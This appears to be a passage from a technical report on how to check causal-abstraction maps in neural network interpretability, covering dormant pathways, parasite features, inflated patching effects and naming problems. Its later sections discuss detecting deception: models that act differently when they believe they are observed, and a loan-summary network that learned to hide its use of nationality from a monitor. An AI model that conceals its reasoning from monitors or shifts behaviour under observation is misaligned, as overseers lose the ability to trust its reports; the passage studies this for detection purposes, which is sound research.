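The checker can also measure how IIA rises as the map becomes more complex. In the 410M Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which suggests that training made the variable easier to extract. However, there is no accepted rule for how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal state. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity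 but never settled on one.

### Searching an untrained network

Another precaution is to run the same kind of search as the proposer on an untrained network with the same architecture, using the same data, class of maps and amount of compute. If the untrained network scores about as well as the trained one, the trained network's high score is weak evidence about what it learned. The eight-layer reversible map fails this control on Pythia.

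Checking a map takes less work than finding one, but this control removes much of that advantage because the checker has to run a search, preferably on several random networks. The control also tests the class of maps instead of the submitted map. If a network stores a variable non-linearly and only a flexible search can find it, the same search may also succeed on an untrained network. The checker must then reject a true map or leave the question open.

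Passing the control shows that the score depends on training, but the high-level model may still be wrong. The circuit without a second equality could pass, because its very simple map relies on structure that an untrained network would probably lack.

A checker can fit a rival high-level model to the same trained network and compare its score with the submitted model's. In the original DAS experiments, for instance, linear maps fitted a high-level model that represents both equalities far better than one that represents the first object's identity. If every rival scored as well as the submitted model, the score would be no reason to prefer the submitted model.

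### Testing on new kinds of input

The checker can also hold back whole objects or names, instead of just new combinations of familiar ones. If the equality task has 100 objects, the proposer might fit the map on 80, and the checker would test it on inputs made only from the other 20. A table built from the first 80 has no entries for these inputs. The checker should first confirm that the network solves the task on these inputs.

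A true map can fail this test if the search used too few objects and found a rotation that fits only those. The checker can then ask for a new map fitted on more objects, and hold back others for testing. Or the network may use a different procedure on the new inputs, in which case the map may still be right for a narrower range of inputs.

The transfer test doesn't catch every map that adds its own computation. The map for the circuit without a second equality uses only truth values, so it works for any objects that the circuit handles correctly. Of the four restrictions, only the linear one reliably excludes it. A reasonable policy is to admit linear maps by default and to admit a non-linear map only if it passes both the untrained-network control and the transfer test. The proposer of a non-linear map should also state the form of the encoding in advance, for example that direction encodes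 the symbol and size encodes the position.

### Several high-level models for one network

Even under these restrictions, more than one high-level model may pass. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, a model that stores only the first equality is a less detailed version of the model that stores both, so both models can be true.

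Two rival models can each describe Geiger and colleagues' circuit exactly. In one, the circuit computes the first equality and the answer separately. The other is the two-equality model, which is exact after a non-linear change of coordinates. The models differ on whether the circuit stores the second equality, but each predicts every swap correctly under its own map, so swap tests can't distinguish them unless the checker restricts the maps.

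*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead presents a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to say what it is. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal states into another's. The score is near 1 if a network resembles the other network about as closely as it resembles its own variants, and near 0 if the two similarities clearly differ.

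To test the method, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count. They made 100 transformers for each procedure. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

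This could save a checker work, since a map accepted for a small network would be a good candidate for a larger one that shares its interpretation. But the method requires knowing which parts of each network matter for the task, and it relies on linear similarity. The checker would still have to decide which maps to trust.

### When the blocks are known

Some of the freedom in choosing coordinates is harmless. A map assigns a block of coordinates to each variable. Recoding each block separately, however elaborately, doesn't change the effect of swapping a whole block, because the source's entire block still replaces the base's. A map can therefore add its own computation only by mixing blocks.

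*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) proves that a reversible change of coordinates preserves every exact abstraction built on a given set of blocks if it only recodes within blocks and rearranges coordinates, provided that the map keeps track of where each block went. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

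Their example has two blocks of one bit each. The change of coordinates replaces the first bit with one that records whether the two old bits differ, and keeps the second bit the same. An intervention that sets the old first bit to 0 therefore sets the new first bit to a copy of the second bit, not to a fixed value. The map for the circuit without a second equality mixes its two coordinates in nearly the same way.

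If a checker knew the right blocks, it would not need to restrict the coding within them. Two lines of work show how to identify blocks under certain conditions. Independent subspace analysis recovers blocks that vary independently of one another. Results on additive decoders apply when the data is a sum of separate contributions from each block and some further assumptions hold. Both leave open the order of the blocks and the coding inside them, which is harmless by Zaghw and colleagues' theorem.

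These conditions may hold in a toy task where the two pairs of objects are drawn independently. They are much less plausible for a language model, since many concepts in text tend to occur together. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and the abstraction as given, so their theorem doesn't help a checker find either in a trained network.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data. They used synthetic data and autoencoders whose structure matched the way the data were generated. Four of the ten additional networks reconstructed the data well enough to use. When the researchers changed a block in a reference network and transferred the change to these four, the normalised squared error was at most 0.012. The idea can therefore work when the blocks are recoverable, but these networks were designed to make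 recovery likely.

If the blocks can't be identified, accepting a map supports only the claim that, given the admitted class of maps and the submitted choice of blocks, the high-level model predicts how the network responds to the stated interventions. The network may still store different variables, and a rival model with different blocks might also pass. The accepted claim should therefore name the class of maps, the blocks and any rival models the checker tried.

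## Maps that pass the tests and still misdescribe the network

A linear map can't compare the two equalities itself, but it still determines which directions of the internal state a swap overwrites. A language model's layer has thousands of directions, and overwriting some of them changes the output just as the high-level model predicts, even though the network never uses them for that purpose. A map that picks these directions also passes tests on fresh random swaps, so those tests don't reveal the problem.

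### A neuron that is normally silent

The simplest case has three hidden neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, wrote down a network that copies its input, a single number x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first also holds x but is "causally disconnected", meaning that nothing downstream uses it. The second is "dormant", meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary run, but setting it to another value would change the output.

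Suppose the high-level model has one variable, which stores x. The correct map assigns it to the third neuron. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron from the source gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as predicted.

Now take a map that assigns the variable to the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2.

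1. The source's component along this direction is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
2. Moving the base by that amount along the direction adds (2, 2, 0).
3. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

This map also gives the right answer for every base and source, so its IIA is 100%. But the patch leaves the third neuron at the base's value. It takes information about the source from the disconnected neuron and uses it to activate the dormant one. A rotation is enough to build this map, so allowing only rotations doesn't exclude it.

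Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. Earlier researchers had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the order of the names. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

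Each patch was scored by how much it reduced the network's preference for the correct name. A score of 0% means the preference did not change, and 100% means the network had no preference on average.

| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward block in layer 8 | Internal state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
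| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward block, the learned direction removes nearly half of the preference. But patching the whole block slightly strengthens the preference, and most of the learned direction's effect vanishes without the part that nothing reads. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They regard the direction in the right-hand column as faithful, since its effect barely depends on the disconnected part. (No direction there is disconnected from everything, so they removed the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

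They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the city the network named for a landmark, for instance from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower. Those effects also disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole block did almost nothing.

Both tests take little compute. Each needs one more patched run per pair of inputs, and the checker can calculate the disconnected part once from the weights.

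### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They first applied the test to the third neuron of the toy network, which certainly carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the way to 5, so the test would reject the correct map.

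The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A patch normally uses a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to (0, 2, 1)/√5 brings the output back to 5. Rescaling therefore reduces the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make it worse. The test still can't separate the two maps after rescaling, because the mixed direction leaves the same remainder and would also pass. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct neuron does. Patching the entire hidden state also gives 5 for both maps, so it doesn't separate them either.

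They argue more generally, from geometry, that a true representation will usually have some disconnected part. Ordinary inputs move the internal state along certain directions, and these need not avoid the directions that have no effect on later layers. In the toy network, for example, the first neuron varies with every input although it affects nothing downstream. This is a good reason not to reject a map merely for having a disconnected part, but it doesn't make the mixed direction a correct description of how the network copies x.

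Wu and colleagues also note that the learned direction in the feed-forward block changed the network's answer on at most 4.2% of swaps, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They interpret this as a failed search, and a checker would agree, because an IIA of 4.2% wouldn't meet any sensible acceptance criterion. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that networks often spread a signal over several components, so one component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The experiments on facts are also harder to dismiss as failed searches, because the patches there did change the answer.

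Later work has moved the argument away from disconnected directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues accept that using one isn't wrong in itself, but they object to joining two directions that have no causal connection in the network. They treat the original illusion as a special case of this. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) don't settle which label applies, and measure how much of an effect the network itself produces. They note that even the direction that passed as faithful moved the output further than the entire internal state did, 140.7% against 123.6%.

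Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, which is reasonable if the question is what someone could make the network do. But a causal abstraction map is usually meant to describe what the network does on ordinary runs, and a pathway that is inactive on all of those runs can't support that description.

### Parasite features

Even without a disconnected direction, a false map can combine a discriminative direction, which separates internal states into two groups by some property of the input, with a steering direction, along which pushing the internal state predictably changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature when the network itself doesn't link the two.

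Their example is a high-level model in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent English language model doesn't work like this. Adding a neuron that is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but has no outgoing connections, doesn't change the language model's behaviour.

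Suppose another coordinate controls the verb. The model outputs "are" when this coordinate is positive, and every singular subject sets it to −0.5. Writing the gender coordinate first and the verb coordinate second, the man's state is (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is (1, −0.5). A false map assigns the gender variable to the direction at 45 degrees between the two coordinates. The woman's state minus the man's is (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the 45-degree direction is (1, 1). Swapping the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence adds (1, 1) to his state. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are".

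In this example the swap moves the verb coordinate by half the difference in gender, which is the most that a rotation can achieve. Other linear maps have no such limit. A swap of one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes to. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, provided that r · w = 1, so the map can read gender and move the verb coordinate as far as it likes.

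Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map makes every swap succeed if the two groups are far enough apart relative to the scatter within each and no state lies too close to the boundary between the two outputs. The directions may even be perpendicular. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

#### The agreement and addition experiments

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the entire internal state and then applies an invertible linear change to the first two coordinates. A swap replaces the first of these two coordinates.

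For the gender example, Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. The maps had strong effects in Pythia-1b, and the researchers repeated the experiment in two more networks. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting maps to rotations isn't necessarily safe.

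A checker could reject this submission without any swaps, because the high-level model predicts "are" for a sentence about a woman while the network outputs "is". A parasite is much harder to notice when the network performs the task.

Two-digit addition is an example of a task where a map can score well and still misdescribe the network. In the public benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS with rotations located the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B with an IIA of only 65%. Sutter and colleagues reached at least 96.6% with more flexible maps. The higher score does not establish that Llama has a carry variable that rotations were too rigid to isolate.

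However, the same kind of map also worked for high-level models that make no sense as descriptions of addition. Sutter and colleagues trained maps in which swapping the carry should change the answer by some number n other than 10, such as 3. Every n from 1 to 9 also gave at least 96.6%. Each of these high-level models can still produce correct sums on ordinary runs if its other variables make up the difference, so ordinary accuracy can't rule any of them out. Their high scores are strong evidence that a high score gives little support to the model with n = 10.

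#### Tests for parasites

Fitting absurd rivals is probably the most convincing test, but each rival requires a new search. For the addition task, one search took 95 minutes per layer on a single graphics card. Sutter and colleagues also used two tests that need no further training.

One check is to plot how the output depends on the two mapped coordinates. The researchers moved randomly chosen test inputs to points all over the plane and recorded how each output changed. For a genuine feature, each group of inputs already lies in the region that produces its own output, which is what they saw when they repeated the procedure for ordinary subject-verb agreement. For the parasites, both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change. The groups were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The plot takes one run per point, but it is hard to extend to variables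 that occupy many coordinates.

The other test is to delete the mapped coordinates and see whether the network still performs the task. Deleting the two carry coordinates lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 points. Llama evidently doesn't rely much on the carry coordinates, but the test isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

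Testing on new kinds of input may not expose a wrong map. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review appear to control whether Llama called it positive or negative, with food meaning negative and entertainment meaning positive. On nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training data, swaps between topics still made the predicted label 37 times more probable relative to the other. Swaps between two nouns of the same topic also shifted the odds, which they shouldn't have, so a checker who scores those pairs separately would notice a problem.

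The weak point of this work is its notion of causally unrelated directions, which Sutter and colleagues don't formally define. They say it should usually be enough that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or that moving along one doesn't shift the boundary set by the other. They also acknowledge that finding a parasitic carry doesn't show that Llama lacks a real one, which it could store non-linearly.

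### Effects larger than the whole

Replacing the internal state only along a learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the entire state at the same place, even though the entire state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a calculation. Let Δ be the difference between the source's internal state and the base's, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, which means treating that response as constant between the two states, replacing the entire state changes the output by w · Δ.

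Now split the state into perpendicular directions d1, d2 and so on. A swap along one of them changes the output by (w · dj)(dj · Δ), and these effects add up:

Σj (w · dj)(dj · Δ) = w · Δ

One direction can have a larger effect than the entire state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For example, if the entire state has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the remaining directions must have a combined effect of −2.

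In their two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does a swap along the first coordinate. A swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354. A swap along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, because it moves the second coordinate back by the same amount. The halfway direction therefore has a larger effect than the first coordinate, even though it describes the change less accurately.

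If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinates still has an effect of 0.5. This extreme case of the same geometry is the dormant pathway described earlier.

When all pairs of inputs share one readout direction, the largest effect a single direction can have, relative to the whole, is

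½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output depends on. At 60 degrees this is 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. That allows about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

#### The training objective determines the excess

The natural unit for these effects is the total effect, which is the change in the log odds of the two answers when the source input completely replaces the base input. Patching the whole state just before the output produces exactly this change. On a film review task, DAS trained with cross-entropy reached 3.0 times the total effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer approaches 1, so training keeps increasing the effect well beyond what the network itself produces.

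Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the same starting directions and changed only the objective, penalising the squared distance between the swap's effect and the total effect for each pair. They ran both versions on up to 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the swap's typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With the new objective, the median distance from the total effect was 3%.

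Most locations in the network pass on only part of the total effect, so the baseline for a learned direction has to be whole-state patching at the same location. Cross-entropy DAS produced a significantly larger effect than this baseline at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models. In the film-review task, replacing the entire state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen produced about a tenth of the total effect, while swapping only the learned direction produced 0.86. When the researchers held the later attention patterns at their values from the base run, 89% of the learned direction's effect disappeared. The swap had mainly made later positions attend more to the word, rather than passing on what the network normally sends from there.

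Training DAS to match the total effect doesn't solve the problem inside the network, because that target is still larger than the effect each location passes on. Training it to match the effect of patching the whole state at each location brought the learned effects close to that value. This is a sensible objective if the checker runs the search.

IIA can both show and hide inflation. At 8,800 of the inflated locations, the learned direction produced the source's answer significantly more often than whole-state patching did, with medians of 33% and 16%. But IIA records only which answer wins, so when both kinds of swap succeed on every test, it can't show that one has a much larger effect. Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice results therefore need some caution. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS had an IIA of 93% against 77% for whole-state patching, and the difference could reflect a better-isolated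 variable, an inflated effect or some of each.

#### When an excess is legitimate

Under a correct map, swapping one variable can have a larger effect than replacing the entire state. On the equality task, swapping only the first equality from (A,B,B,C) into (A,A,B,B) should change the answer to false, because the second equality stays true. Replacing the entire state makes both equalities false, so the answer stays true.

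A checker who uses whole-state patching as a reference should therefore choose pairs in which the source's own answer matches the predicted answer. With (A,B,C,C) as the source, only the first equality differs, and both kinds of swap should give false. Such pairs can't expose a map that moves too much information, so the checker also needs the harder pairs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation in subject-verb agreement tasks, where the original pairs changed both the noun and its number. On new pairs that changed only the number, cross-entropy DAS still reached a median of 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, depending on the model, so a second feature with an opposing effect didn't cause the excess.

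#### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following steps wherever somebody reports a learned effect.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with a confidence interval. The reference is either the effect of patching the location alone or the effect it adds to a patch of one other part of the sentence in the same layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
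2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If the reference shows no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend measuring the learned effect with attention frozen. Altogether, this requires at most five patched runs per pair and no gradients, so checking 738 test pairs takes at most 3,690 runs.

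The third step would catch the gender parasite, because replacing the man's entire state with the woman's leaves the verb singular, which makes the reference effect zero. Cross-entropy DAS had effects of this kind at 4,300 locations, though most were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so a false direction passes if its effect matches that of the whole state, as the mixed direction in the three-neuron network does. A carry parasite could also pass. The sums 27 + 64 and 20 + 61 have the same final digit and the same sum of tens digits, so they differ only in the carry. Patching the whole state should change 91 to 81 wherever the network passes that difference on, and a parasite that makes the same change has an effect of the same size. The reference can also be too low if the network needs three or more parts of a sentence together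 to produce its effect.

### States the network never visits

Any swap can produce an internal state that no ordinary input produces. In the three-neuron network, the first and third neurons are always equal on ordinary runs, but they differ after both the correct swap, which gives (1, 0, 5), and the false one, which gives (3, 2, 1). The mismatch doesn't affect the output of the correct swap, because nothing reads the first neuron. The false swap succeeds by setting the second neuron, which is 0 on every ordinary run, to 2.

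Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence in a paper on "divergent representations". According to the 2026 papers by Sutter and colleagues and by Tanyel and Ayvaz, a divergence is harmless if it stays within directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways and so changes behaviour in ways that never occur in ordinary runs. An unusual internal state is therefore not enough to reject a map.

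A checker can look for pernicious cases by comparing how later parts of the network activate on swapped and ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2's feed-forward block. On ordinary runs, the block's output hardly depended on the order of the names. On swapped runs, it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction. Recording these activations takes little extra compute, but the checker has to know which later parts matter. In this case, that knowledge came from a long manual study of the circuit.

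Measuring how far a swap moves the internal state isn't a good substitute. A swap along one direction never moves the state further than replacing all of it would, so the change can look small even when it opens a hidden pathway. Parasite features are even harder to detect this way. Sutter and colleagues note that their steering direction may be active on some ordinary inputs, so the edited state can be one the network normally reaches on other inputs. In the gender example, the swap may put the network in a state much like the one it reaches with a plural subject.

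Training the map to imitate the source run's full set of next-word probabilities doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Bao and colleagues proposed this objective because they expected it to overfit less than cross-entropy, which maximises the probability of a single answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested both at 4,630 locations where patching the whole state had no clear positive effect. Maps trained with the proposed objective still had larger effects than whole-state patching at 3,720 of these locations, compared with 4,300 for maps trained with cross-entropy.

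| Failure | Symptom | Test and extra cost | Is the test reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant pathway | The swap works, but patching the whole component does little, or the effect vanishes without the disconnected part | Patch the whole component, then the direction without its disconnected part: two more runs per pair | No. Both tests miss the three-neuron example, and the second can reject a true map |
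| Parasite feature | Inputs separate along one direction while the output changes along another, and absurd rivals score equally well | Plot the outputs (one run per point), delete the coordinates (one run per test input) or fit rivals (a new search for each) | No. The tests give useful evidence, but "causally unrelated" has no formal definition |
| Inflated effect | A learned part changes the output more than the entire state | Compare with whole-state patching: up to five patched runs per pair | Mostly, for the size of the effect and on pairs where the source's answer is the predicted one |
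| Harmful unnatural state | Later parts of the network behave as they never do on ordinary runs | Record later activations on swapped and ordinary runs: little extra compute, but it requires knowing where to look | No. An unusual state can be harmless, and a parasite can produce a familiar one |

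## What people still have to judge

If a map passes every test so far, including the checks for dormant pathways and inflated effects, the checker has good evidence that certain parts of the network play certain causal roles. A person still has to judge whether the proposer's names for those roles fit, and whether the map answers the question somebody wants to use it to answer about the network.

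### The score does not depend on the names

In the equality task, a proposer could rename Y1 from "first pair equal" to "the model is honest" without changing the rules. Every prediction would stay the same, so an IIA of 100% would not change.

This example wouldn't mislead anyone, because the rule is one line long and plainly compares two objects. If the rule were several hundred lines long, or were a trained classifier, most readers would rely on the name.

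Names can mislead even when careful researchers choose them. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested this on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may suit the sentences researchers first studied the head on, but a reader would take it to describe what the head does in general.

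One easy precaution is to replace every name with a letter and ask someone who hasn't seen the originals to name the variables from their rules. If that person names Y1 "first pair equal" and the proposer named it "the model is honest", the proposer needs to explain the difference.

### Where the cheap check ends

To predict the result of a swap, the checker needs the values of the high-level variables on the base and source inputs. For equality, a program can compute these values for any number of tests, and nobody will dispute them. For example, it can find that Y1 is false on (A,B,B,C) by comparing A with B.

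Suppose the high-level model describes a language model that reports on its own work. Its two variables are O, "the network believes it is observed", and G, "the network's goal is to be truthful". The report is honest if either is true. If both are false on the base input and O is true on the source input, replacing O's base value with its source value should turn a dishonest report into an honest one. To run this test, the checker needs one input on which the network believes it is observed and another on which it doesn't. The checker can write "nobody will read this conversation" in a prompt, but the network may not believe it.

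*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to take this problem seriously. It examines MASK, a public honesty test whose prompts pressure a language model to lie. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models directly, all except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the models' suspicion.

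Wrong labels can make a true map fail or a false map pass. Suppose the predicted output depends on O in every test, and the checker mislabels 10% of the sources. A true map then scores 90% and fails a 95% criterion. A false map that only tracks whether the prompt *mentions* an observer can score 100%, because the checker based the labels on the same wording. The false pass is more dangerous, because checkers look into surprising failures but rarely question a perfect score.

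A label can also become wrong when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's language model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So a checker who establishes what a network believes under one prompt can't assume that it believes the same under a similar one.

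Goals are even harder to judge. Smith and colleagues discuss a network that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, so the network learned to describe those applicants more critically. A high-level model of this behaviour could contain the goal "hide the use of nationality from the monitor" or only a reflex that links some nationalities to critical wording, and both versions can predict the same summaries on all the training inputs.

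To tell the goal from the reflex, a checker could try to convince the network that the monitor is off. A network with the goal might then mention nationality openly, while one with the reflex should behave as before. But the checker would have to know whether the network was convinced, which is the same problem as with O. Smith and colleagues expect that the reflex is the better explanation, given how narrow the training was, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

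Some methods partly get around this problem. The checker can ask the network what it believes, but the answer is least reliable when the network is keeping up a lie. Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive can settle whether the network is being deceptive, but a checker who relied on it alone would label deception as honest whenever the intention wasn't written down. The checker can get more examples by looking for statements the network believes are false, instead of for deception, but still has to know what the network believes.

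The network may also have no part that corresponds to the variable. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* contrasts descriptions of a system's beliefs and goals with descriptions of its algorithm. Sometimes the two line up neatly, as with a direction in a language model's internal state that reliably triggers refusals. But a belief might consist of many simpler states, or exist in several overlapping versions. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, yet no single fact about its algorithm corresponds to that knowledge. One reply in the discussion under the paper accepts that some beliefs and goals may line up neatly with the algorithm, but objects to assuming that they always will.

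| Variable | How the checker gets its value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first pair is equal | Compare two objects | Almost nothing |
| The prompt says that someone is watching | Search the text | The search misses unusual wording |
| The network believes it is observed | Infer it from the prompt, answers or written reasoning | The network may doubt the prompt or conceal its belief |
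| The network's goal | Compare its behaviour across situations | A reflex may produce the same behaviour |

The easy check works only for the first two rows. For a submission about O, the checker should ask the proposer to restate the claim using a rule that anyone can run, such as "the prompt says that someone is watching". Swap tests can settle the restated claim, and people can then argue about how much it reveals about belief. If the proposer supplies a classifier as the rule, the classifier is part of the submission, so the checker must also test it against trusted labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that producing such labels can take substantial human effort even for one concept.

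### True maps that miss the point

A map might pass every swap test and have good names but still not answer the checker's question. Suppose the checker wants to know whether a language model lies about its test results, but the map covers grammar. It shows where the model stores whether the subject is plural and how this determines the verb. "The tests pass" and "the tests fail" both have a plural subject and a plural verb, so the map doesn't show which one the model will write, or why.

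The checker can first measure how much of the network's behaviour a map leaves out by sampling outputs from ordinary use and counting how many the high-level model predicts. If the grammar map determines one word in 20, it leaves the other 95% of words unexplained.

A high-level model's agreement with a network should be measured separately on the network's errors. If a network is right 95% of the time, a high-level model that always gives the correct answer will agree with it 95% of the time but explain none of its mistakes, which may be what people are worried about. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with full networks separately on correct and incorrect answers, using name completion, a code documentation task and six settings from the MIB benchmark. Many of the circuits closely reproduced the correct answers but missed most of the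 errors. The same comparison would work for a causal abstraction map.

The checker can draw 1,000 real inputs and count how many the high-level model applies to. A model of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store..." may apply to none of them, which would put its coverage below roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Coverage of the internal state is harder to express as a number. A map might assign two of the 4,096 coordinates in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of coordinates is a poor measure of their importance. The trigger neurons could be a tiny part of the modified equality network and still reverse its answer. It is more informative to replace everything outside the map with values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, and record how often the output changes.

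#### Proving that something is absent

Many safety questions are about whether a mechanism is absent, such as whether anything in a network makes it deceive its users. One clear example can prove that such a mechanism exists, but to show that there is none, the checker has to rule it out everywhere, including in the parts that nobody has explained. In a network with 8 billion parameters, explaining 99.9% of them would leave 8 million unexplained. That is over 760 times as many as in the digit-reading network that Hadad and colleagues verified, and would leave plenty of room for a complete mechanism.

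If the high-level model reproduces nearly everything useful that the network does, people could discard the unexplained part and run the high-level model instead. Nothing hidden in the discarded part could then affect the result. This would work in principle, but existing explanations lose too much performance. Even for a small network that checks parentheses, Redwood Research's complete explanation preserved only 72% of the performance.

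A failed search is also weak evidence of absence, because it depends on what people thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined precisely enough to label. Similarly, a map covers only the variables that its proposer chose to include.

### How large a model a person can follow

The two-equality model has three rules, and its two intermediate variables have four combinations of values. A person can check all of it in a minute. With a larger model, a person may be able to follow one input through the rules without understanding what the model does in every case.

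If a careful person takes ten seconds per rule and gets one rule in 100 wrong, following one input through 69 rules takes about 12 minutes and has a 50% chance of at least one mistake. Checking every case becomes impractical much sooner. Ten true-or-false variables have 1,024 combinations, which take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Twenty variables have over a million, which would take four months without a break. These speeds are guesses, but a person who worked twice as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time. A reasonable limit for checking by hand is therefore about ten variables when covering every case, or several dozen rules when following a single case.

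The form of the rules also matters. A table for adding 1 to 12 months to any month has 144 entries, but a person only needs to remember "add, and subtract 12 if the result is over 12". An arbitrary table of the same size has no such short rule.

Researchers tend to keep their own explanations well below these limits. Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components each, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven roles. The 64 attention heads that help LLaMA-7B track which object is in which box have only four roles. Such short descriptions are easy to read but don't always fit. Haklay and colleagues found several heads in the LLaMA-7B circuit whose behaviour did not consistently match their published role.

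If a high-level model has 500 variables, a person might ask a second AI to explain it. Swap tests would still check the model, but the person would be relying on an untested summary, which could describe 499 variables accurately and leave out the one that matters.

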